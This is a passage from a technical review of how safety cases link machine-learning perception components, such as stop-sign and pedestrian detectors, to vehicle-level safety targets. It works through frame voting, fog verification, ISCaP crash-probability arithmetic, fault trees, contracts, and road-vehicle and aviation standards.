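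Waiting longer before braking would filter out more false signs but miss more real ones. A rule that required detection in 30 consecutive frames would add a second of delay, or 14 metres at 50 km/h. If misses were independent, a detector that only just met SR1 would detect the sign in all 30 frames from a given starting frame only 21 per cent of the time (0.95³⁰). The designers could relax the rule to 25 frames in 30, but the choice of threshold affects both hazards. Meeting SR1 and SR2 separately therefore does not show that any single rule in the decision software will control both hazards.

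### Voting over several frames

If a pedestrian detector is right in 80 per cent of frames, the majority vote from the 2021 guidance is right 94.2 per cent of the time over five frames with independent errors, but only 80 per cent of the time if the detector is always right or wrong in all five together.

An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose, for illustration, that in 30 per cent of cases all five frames share the same result, and that in the rest they are independent. The accuracy of the vote is then

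0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.942 = 0.90

The error rate rises from 5.8 to about 10 per cent. With an unlimited number of frames, the independent cases would all come out right, but accuracy on the shared ones would stay at 80 per cent. Overall accuracy would then be only 94 per cent, slightly worse than with five independent frames.

In the example from Hawkins and colleagues, the detector cannot always meet the 80 per cent requirement, so its accuracy per frame may be lower. The table includes 70 per cent as an illustration.

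| Accuracy in each frame | Five independent frames | 30% of cases shared | All cases shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94.2% | 89.9% | 80% |
| 70% | 83.7% | 79.6% | 70% |

In the second row, a team that assumed independence would conclude that voting had brought the detector above 80 per cent. With 30 per cent of cases shared, the detector is still just below 80 per cent.

A team can estimate the shared part from its own tests by comparing the accuracy of the vote with the value for independent frames. For an 80 per cent detector, the shared part c is

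c = (94.2 − measured accuracy) ÷ 14.2

so a measured 90 per cent implies about 0.3. The team should repeat this for each condition that worries the experts, because errors may be nearly independent at noon and almost fully shared at dusk. Even 94.2 per cent would be a poor result for pedestrian safety, since it leaves about one case in 17 wrong. The car gets further votes as it approaches, but these are often wrong for the same reason as the first.

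### What a proof about fog adds

Fog affects every frame of an approach, so it can cause long gaps in detection. In the 2025 stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues use DeepCert to find the highest fog level at which the detector still meets MLR1 (a mean average precision of at least 0.90). The level they give, 0.5, is illustrative.

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, represent haze by mixing each pixel x of an image with a fog colour C:

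x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

The haze level ε ranges from 0, which leaves the image unchanged, to 1, which turns it into a plain block of colour. For testing, DeepCert applies one value of ε at a time and checks the label. For formal verification, it uses a program called Marabou to search for any ε between 0 and a chosen bound at which a wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. If Marabou proves that none exists, the network classifies that image correctly at every haze level up to the bound.

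In the DeepCert experiments, testing found that a small network first misclassified one picture of a truck at a haze level of 0.365. Marabou found a failure at a lower level, 0.072, where the network labelled the truck a car. The label was correct again at 0.18 and changed to "bird" in thicker haze. A tester who tried only a few levels could easily have missed the failure at 0.072.

The proofs had a narrow scope, however. The networks classified images of 32 by 32 pixels. The formal results on speed signs covered only 30 images and the two smallest networks, which classified 82 and 85 per cent of unaltered signs correctly. Testing and proof gave the same limit for those 30 images. The four larger networks, including the two that classified more than 98 per cent of unaltered signs correctly, had only test results.

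Object detectors are even harder to verify formally. *LipSSD* (2026) describes formal verification of detectors as limited in scope and not yet applicable to large models. The stop-sign example uses a detector from the YOLO family, and the YOLO-based benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the main part of the network with a much smaller one. A team working on a real stop-sign detector will therefore probably get most of its evidence about performance in fog from tests.

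The limit of 0.5 in the 2025 example also does not prove that the detector is correct on every image. The score falls gradually as fog increases, so the detector must have made errors on some images before the average dropped below 0.90. If those images all show the same badly placed sign, the car may miss that sign on every foggy day.

### From a fog level to a stopping distance

Paterson and colleagues argue that the robustness requirement is met if 0.5 is higher than the fog expected in normal operation. To make that comparison, the team has to know what 0.5 means on a road. The DeepCert formula applies the same haze to the whole image, a simplification that its developers acknowledge. In the fog model used in *FogGuard* (2024), the light that reaches the camera from an object falls exponentially with distance. The haze on an object d metres away is then

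ε = 1 − e^(−βd)

where β measures the density of the fog. By a common meteorological definition, visibility V is the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains, which gives β ≈ 3/V. In a study of driving models, *Lost in Fog* (2026) ties its fog settings to visibility in a similar way, with about 500 metres for light haze and 100 for dense fog. The table applies the formula to a stop sign.

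| Visibility | Haze on a sign 80 m away | Distance at which the haze falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 0.38 | 116 m |
| 350 m | 0.50 | 81 m |
| 200 m | 0.70 | 46 m |
| 100 m | 0.91 | 23 m |

The evidence up to 0.5 therefore covers the full 80 metres of SR1 only when visibility is at least about 350 metres. In dense fog it covers only the last 23 metres, but the illustrative car needs 33 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If the detector first finds the sign at 23 metres, the car crosses the line at about 36 km/h. To stop within 23 metres, the car would have to drive at no more than 40 km/h. At 50 km/h, the evidence covers the car's stopping distance only when visibility is at least about 145 metres.

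These figures are rough because they account only for haze on the sign. In real fog, the road near the car is clearer than the sign and the trees behind it are fainter, and a proof for uniform haze does not cover such an image. Claim G5.8, on how well the formal model represents reality, therefore still needs evidence. *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial case study on a wildfire detector, offers a better example. The team trained a small network to imitate the sensor manufacturer's formula for blur and placed that network in front of the detector for the proof. They judged the imitation error negligible compared with the sensor's noise. A car maker could similarly compare its fog formula with photographs of signs at measured distances and visibilities.

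Even with a realistic fog model, the team would still have to answer in justification J5.2 whether the proven property controls the hazard. *VerifIoU* (2024) presents a method for proving that a detector's box around a runway stays in place when the image changes slightly. Its conclusion leaves open at what distance, and with what threshold, the detection needs to be stable. In the YOLO benchmark, the property holds if at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence. Proving this property gives useful evidence about missed signs, but it doesn't limit additional boxes around objects that are not there.

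### Which gaps AMLAS can close

Teams can deal with much of this inside AMLAS. Under either account, in Stage 2 they can give the simulated detector gaps of one, two or five seconds instead of random misses, which would expose the weakness of SR1. In Stage 5, they can test on complete approaches and report results for each sign. The 2021 guidance also lets them record long gaps in the erroneous behaviour log and requires a system response to them. Under the 2025 article, a minimum visibility would belong in the deployment assumptions log, with a monitor to check it.

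These calculations also depend on conditions outside the detector. On a slippery road where the car decelerates at only 3 m/s², the stopping distance from 50 km/h rises from 33 to 46 metres, and the minimum visibility rises from about 145 to 200 metres. No test of the detector would reveal this change. The consequences of a false detection likewise depend on the brakes and the driver behind.

For these cases, the team needs evidence about the whole car. One option is to test it on the road or track, which the 2021 guidance includes in Activity 16 and the 2025 article leaves to system-level methods such as SACE. Another is to analyse the parts together. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) proposes a probabilistic framework for verifying a system made up of the sensor, the network, the controller and the vehicle's motion, partly because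 direct verification generally works only for networks of modest size.

The two kinds of evidence have to share one tolerance, because the car can run a stop sign either when the detector loses it or when the car fails to stop after a timely detection. If the tolerance is one sign in 500, the engineers might allow one in 1,000 for each cause. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that each cause stays within its limit takes about 3,000 approaches without a failure, and the two results hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence. The detector is easier to test, because engineers can record its output while a person drives. Testing whether the car stops requires it to do its own braking, perhaps mostly in simulation, with enough real stops to check the simulator.

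## How do other methods and standards make the link?

AMLAS and SACE leave engineers to work out the step from a system's safety target to a requirement on one component. Salay and colleagues illustrate how large that step can be with two sample claims from a 2021 template for safety cases of autonomous systems. The top-level claim is that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95 per cent confidence. One of the lowest-level claims is that an object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images that contain them. The template does not show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

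### From missed frames to a crash rate

To fill this gap, Salay and colleagues propose the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), a GSN argument that sits between the safety case for the vehicle and the one for the component. Its top claim is a limit on the probability that one component's perception errors cause a crash. Engineers list the driving scenarios in which such errors are dangerous and, for each one, the sequences of errors that could cause a crash. They then calculate

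probability of a crash = exposure × error rate × crash rate

where exposure is how often the scenario occurs, the error rate is how often the component then makes a dangerous sequence of errors, and the crash rate is how often that sequence ends in a crash. The total is the sum over all the scenarios, plus an allowance for those missing from the list.

In their worked example, a car approaching a stopped car at 40 km/h has to brake. The component is PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data ten times a second.

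1. Braking gently from 40 km/h takes about 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames.
2. If the car stops braking and accelerates, it may no longer be able to stop in time. At the worst point, 19.65 metres from the stopped car, an interruption of 0.48 seconds is enough. The car is then travelling at about 9.4 metres per second, and even emergency braking needs all of the remaining 15.4 metres or so.
3. At ten frames a second, that interruption lasts five frames. The tracking software forgets an object only after nine missed frames in a row, so a crash takes at least 9 + 5 = 14 misses.
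4. The team counts how often the detector misses the car directly ahead, and ignores all its other errors.
5. If misses are independent and each frame has a probability p of a miss, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is

P = Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 14 to 55

(The printed definition of the metric in step 4 counts the frames without a dangerous error, but the example uses the miss rate, as it should.)

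| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Car ahead missed | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with a 99% margin for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |
| Share of driving, at most | 97.3% | 4.3% |

The error rate weighted by these shares is about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume that intersections are 500 metres apart and that each has a stopped car, and they get a final limit of 2.2 in 10 million.

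That figure is a probability per frame. At 40 km/h the car passes 80 intersections an hour, so the limit allows one crash in about 125 hours of driving, or 5,000 kilometres. If the misses are independent, the true rate should be much lower, because the calculation treats any 14 misses as a crash, even scattered ones, and few real intersections have a stopped car. Still, no manufacturer could use this limit to justify releasing a car.

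Crowded scenes account for 89 per cent of the calculated risk because the sample of them was small. The detector did slightly better in them than in other scenes. If the team tested 1,479 crowded frames and again found 4.5 per cent misses, the overall limit would fall to about a ninth of its value with no change to the detector.

Engineers can also work backwards from a tolerable crash rate to the number that AMLAS takes as an input. If they tolerate one crash in 10 million approaches, the detector may miss the car ahead in at most about 4.5 per cent of frames, including the margin. This limit could become an allocated safety requirement with its reasoning attached. When developers retrain the detector, they have to recheck only the miss rates, and the rest of the calculation updates automatically.

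However, cutting the miss rate from 6.7 to 4.5 per cent reduces the calculated risk about a hundredfold only because the formula treats misses as independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that misses probably cluster when the car ahead looks unusual. If the detector fails every time on one stopped car in 1,000, the error rate is at least ten times their limit. They suggest a separate formula for unusual cars, which would need data on how common such cars are.

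ISCaP also takes some inputs from the vehicle's safety case, including the list of hazards, the exposure figures and the tolerable total. For hazards missing from the list, Salay and colleagues suggest a starting point of 0.6 per cent, the share of reported light-vehicle crashes that a US classification of crash scenarios leaves out. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same ways as human-driven cars, which is doubtful because an automated car can fail to see a parked lorry. Salay and colleagues also assume that every other component works as designed, so the argument does not cover a crash caused by a late detection combined with weak brakes.

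### Fault trees for an underwater robot

A fault tree works backwards from a system failure, through logic gates, to the component failures that could cause it. At an AND gate, all inputs must fail, so engineers multiply their probabilities if the failures are independent. At an OR gate, one failure is enough, and the probability for two independent inputs is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use fault trees to set failure probabilities for ML components. Their main case study is a simulated underwater robot that inspects equipment such as pipelines and then docks by itself. An object detector recognises six kinds of object, including a pipe, a gas tank and the docking cage. The analysis has four steps:

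1. The team lists what the mission requires, for example that the robot keep a safe distance from the equipment it inspects.
2. It applies HAZOP, the guide-word method that SACE also adapts, to the data passing between the robot's parts. For the data from the detector to the path-planning software, the guide words "wrong value" lead to misclassification as a cause, and to an unsafe distance or a collision as consequences.
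3. It writes out the chain of events from the misclassification to the loss of safe distance.
4. It joins such chains with logic gates to form a fault tree, then adjusts the component probabilities until the risk at the top is tolerable.

Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) present the hazard analysis in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. They analysed the robot at three separate levels, then connected the results, and found causes and guide words specific to machine learning.

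Dong and colleagues did not reach a number for the detector. They wanted to set the robot's target from the performance of human divers and remote operators, who do this work today, but found too little data on how often people fail at it. Invented figures can show how the last step would work. Suppose that

- the robot may lose its safe distance in at most 1 approach in 1,000;
- a thruster fault causes this in 1 approach in 5,000;
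- a misclassification causes it only if the backup acoustic guidance also fails, which happens 1 time in 50.

If m is the probability of a misclassification, the requirement is

1 − (1 − m/50)(1 − 1/5,000) ≤ 1/1,000

which gives m ≤ 0.04. The detector may therefore misclassify an object in 4 per cent of approaches. If murky, cluttered water made the acoustic guidance fail in one in ten of the cases where the detector also failed, the same detector would exceed the robot's target about fourfold. The tree has to include such shared causes explicitly.

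The team then has to show that the detector meets its figure. Dong and colleagues estimate the probability λ that the model misclassifies the next input it meets in use. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, each small enough that everything in it should have the same label, and calculate

λ = Σ (share of use in cell i) × (error rate in cell i)

They estimate the first term from how densely the collected data fills each cell, and the second by testing many slightly altered inputs within the cell. Errors in common conditions therefore count for more than errors in rare ones. An ordinary test score weights errors this way only if the test set has the same mix of conditions as real use.

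Dong and colleagues' results on simple artificial data are a reason for caution. On one dataset, the model got 8 per cent of the test points wrong, but the method estimated λ at 0.83 per cent, with an upper confidence limit almost the same. The method assumes that the collected data represents real use, and if it does, the test error should also be a fair estimate of λ. The difference is likely due in part to how the method treats cells that contain no data. It takes the model's majority answer in those cells as correct, so a region where the model is consistently wrong counts as almost free of errors. Dong and colleagues accept that this is a strong assumption if such regions exist. Until someone explains the difference, a safety case should report both figures and rely on the higher one.

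Camera images have far too many cells to check, so they compress each image to a few numbers and test a weighted sample. They also tried the method on a wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs, compressing each image to eight numbers. Training the robot's model on deliberately altered images, which usually makes a model more robust, reduced its mean average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80 and its score on one-way signs from 0.99 to 0.52. They warn that this kind of training can make a model less reliable overall when it reduces accuracy this much.

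λ covers only whether the detector labels an object correctly when the object first comes into view. Dong and colleagues leave the arguments about position, timing and tracking for future work. For the stop-sign detector, a small λ would therefore say nothing about a sign that the car finds and then loses, and the fault tree would need another branch for that failure.

### Contracts and broken assumptions

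A contract is a promise with conditions: if the assumptions hold, the component guarantees a certain result. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes it as

for every input i, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

where A stands for the assumptions, M(i) is the ML system's output and G is the guarantee. For a pedestrian detector, an illustrative contract might be:

- Assumptions: it is daylight, visibility is at least 200 metres, the lens is clean, and the pedestrian is within 50 metres and at least half in view.
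- Guarantee: the detector places the pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their actual position and never misses them in more than two frames running.

Burton recommends including limits of the second kind, on successive errors as well as on average ones. Since nobody can check every input, he replaces "every" with a minimum probability, called the acceptance criterion. The team measures

failure rate = inputs where A holds and G fails ÷ inputs where A holds

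and compares one minus this rate with the criterion.

This fraction excludes inputs that break the assumptions. Suppose the detector meets 10,000 inputs in use, and the assumptions hold for 9,000 of them. The guarantee fails on 9 of those 9,000 and on 300 of the other 1,000. It therefore holds for 99.9 per cent of the inputs counted, which meets a criterion of 99.5 per cent, but it fails on 3.1 per cent of all inputs. In logic, "if A then G" is true whenever A is false, so the contract still holds when the detector misses people in the dark.

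Burton points out that a team must also argue that the assumptions are valid and stay true in operation, but does not develop this argument. The argument needs a monitor with its own contract. If the monitor catches 95 per cent of the 1,000 bad inputs and the car then does something safe, total failures fall from 309 to about 24.

Contracts become a link to the system when engineers connect several of them. *Pacti* (2023) presents a software tool that can calculate a missing contract. In its self-driving example, the engineers supply the contract for the whole driving system and the one for the control module, and the tool works out what the object detector must guarantee. The stop-sign car with illustrative brakes, which needs 33 metres to stop from 50 km/h, shows the principle:

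- Car: if visibility is at least 200 metres and the road is dry, the car stops at the line.
- Controller: if the road is dry and the car learns of the sign at least 33 metres away, it stops at the line.
- Detector (calculated): if visibility is at least 200 metres and the road is dry, it reports the sign at least 33 metres away.

On a wet road the car might need 46 metres to stop. If the detector reported the sign at 35 metres and the controller braked correctly, the car would cross the line even though every component had met its contract. Someone must therefore be responsible for the assumption about the road. The detector in the *Pacti* example is also imperfect, so the controller can meet its safety property only with some probability, which the engineers have to carry through the calculation.

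More recent work tries to pass uncertainty from one component to the next along with the guarantee. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a separate contract for each driving situation, with evidence expressed in subjective logic, a form of probability that includes a measure of how much is unknown. The guarantee of a perception component in a given situation becomes evidence for the assumptions of the software that uses its output. Engineers can then update one component without recalculating a single large model of the car. But this support depends on how well the situations in the two contracts match. If the perception contract treats all rain alike and the planning contract distinguishes drizzle from a downpour, the first cannot properly support the second.

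### What the road-vehicle standards add

Car makers already split hazards by cause. ISO 26262, the standard on functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a memory fault in the computer that runs the detector. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough, and hazards from foreseeable misuse. A faded stop sign that the detector cannot recognise belongs under ISO 21448, where it is called a triggering condition.

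As Burton explains, ISO 21448 requires a manufacturer to define quantitative acceptance criteria for each safety goal, and validation targets, which are results that would support the claim that the criteria are met. For example, the criterion could be to miss fewer than one stop sign in 500, and the target could be to detect 1,500 different signs without a miss. The team can then refine the criteria and divide them among subsystems such as perception and decision-making. The team could use a fault tree or ISCaP to calculate each subsystem's share.

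Burton doubts that testing alone will show that an ML system meets its criteria. Failures are not spread evenly over the inputs, so the measured failure rate depends on which inputs the testers choose, and a lower target rate needs a more precise estimate. He would add evidence about the model's known weaknesses and about how well other software catches its errors.

The newer document specific to AI is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, first published in December 2024 and still current in June 2026. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO uses to publish guidance before there is agreement on a full international standard. It applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds and addresses unsafe behaviour of the whole vehicle, including behaviour caused by poor AI outputs. The contents list of ISO's 2024 draft has a clause on applying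 ISO 26262 to AI systems (6.1) and one called "Interactions with encompassing system-level safety activities" (6.2). A team using AMLAS should start with clause 6.2, because it concerns the boundary where AMLAS relies on assumption A1.1.

For *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues worked with Porsche on an assurance case for a chassis control system. They had to depart from earlier approaches based on ISO 26262, an older standard that did not fit machine learning neatly. They found that choosing an easily interpretable ML technique made the case easier to argue. That choice is much harder for a camera-based detector, where the best models are large neural networks.

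### Aviation

Aviation still relies mostly on standards written for conventional software. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the industry's technical standards, set up a joint committee on machine learning in 2019. It has published a taxonomy and a statement of concerns about current certification methods. Its main product will be a process standard for aeronautical systems and equipment that use machine learning, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE.

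EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Slides from SAE International (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date, while EUROCAE's list of documents gave 31 December 2026. Because these dates differ, an aircraft supplier should check whether the final text has been published before citing the standard in a safety case, and should not treat the consultation draft as final.

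In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, gives applicants guidance that draws the development process as a W. The team verifies the trained model at the middle of the W. It then converts the model for the aircraft's computer, verifies the converted version, integrates it into the wider system and checks the result against the original requirements. Paterson and colleagues ask for a similar second verification in the 2025 article, where they rerun tests on the compressed stop-sign detector, but EASA makes it a fixed part of the process.

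### Where each method places the link

| Method | Where the link lies | Evidence | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS, 2021 | Requirements allocated in Stage 1; tests of the system in Stage 6 | Model verification and scenario tests | The allocated requirements are right |
| AMLAS, 2025 | Same requirements; checks of the real platform in Stage 6 | Model verification, platform checks and integration tests | Same, and someone else tests the whole system |
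| SACE | Requirements passed down the design, tier by tier | Tests or proofs at one or more tiers | An ordinary safety process covers conventional hazards |
| ISCaP | Crash probability split into exposure, error rate and crash rate | Counts of dangerous errors in each condition | Other components work as designed; misses are independent in the worked example |
| Fault trees | Logic gates between component and system failures | Error probability weighted by expected use | The tree includes all shared causes; the data represents real use |
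| Contracts | One component's guarantee meets the next one's assumption | Failure rate on inputs that satisfy the assumptions | The assumptions hold in use, or a monitor notices when they fail |
| ISO 21448 | Acceptance criteria for the vehicle, divided among subsystems | Results that reach the validation targets | The test scenarios represent real driving |
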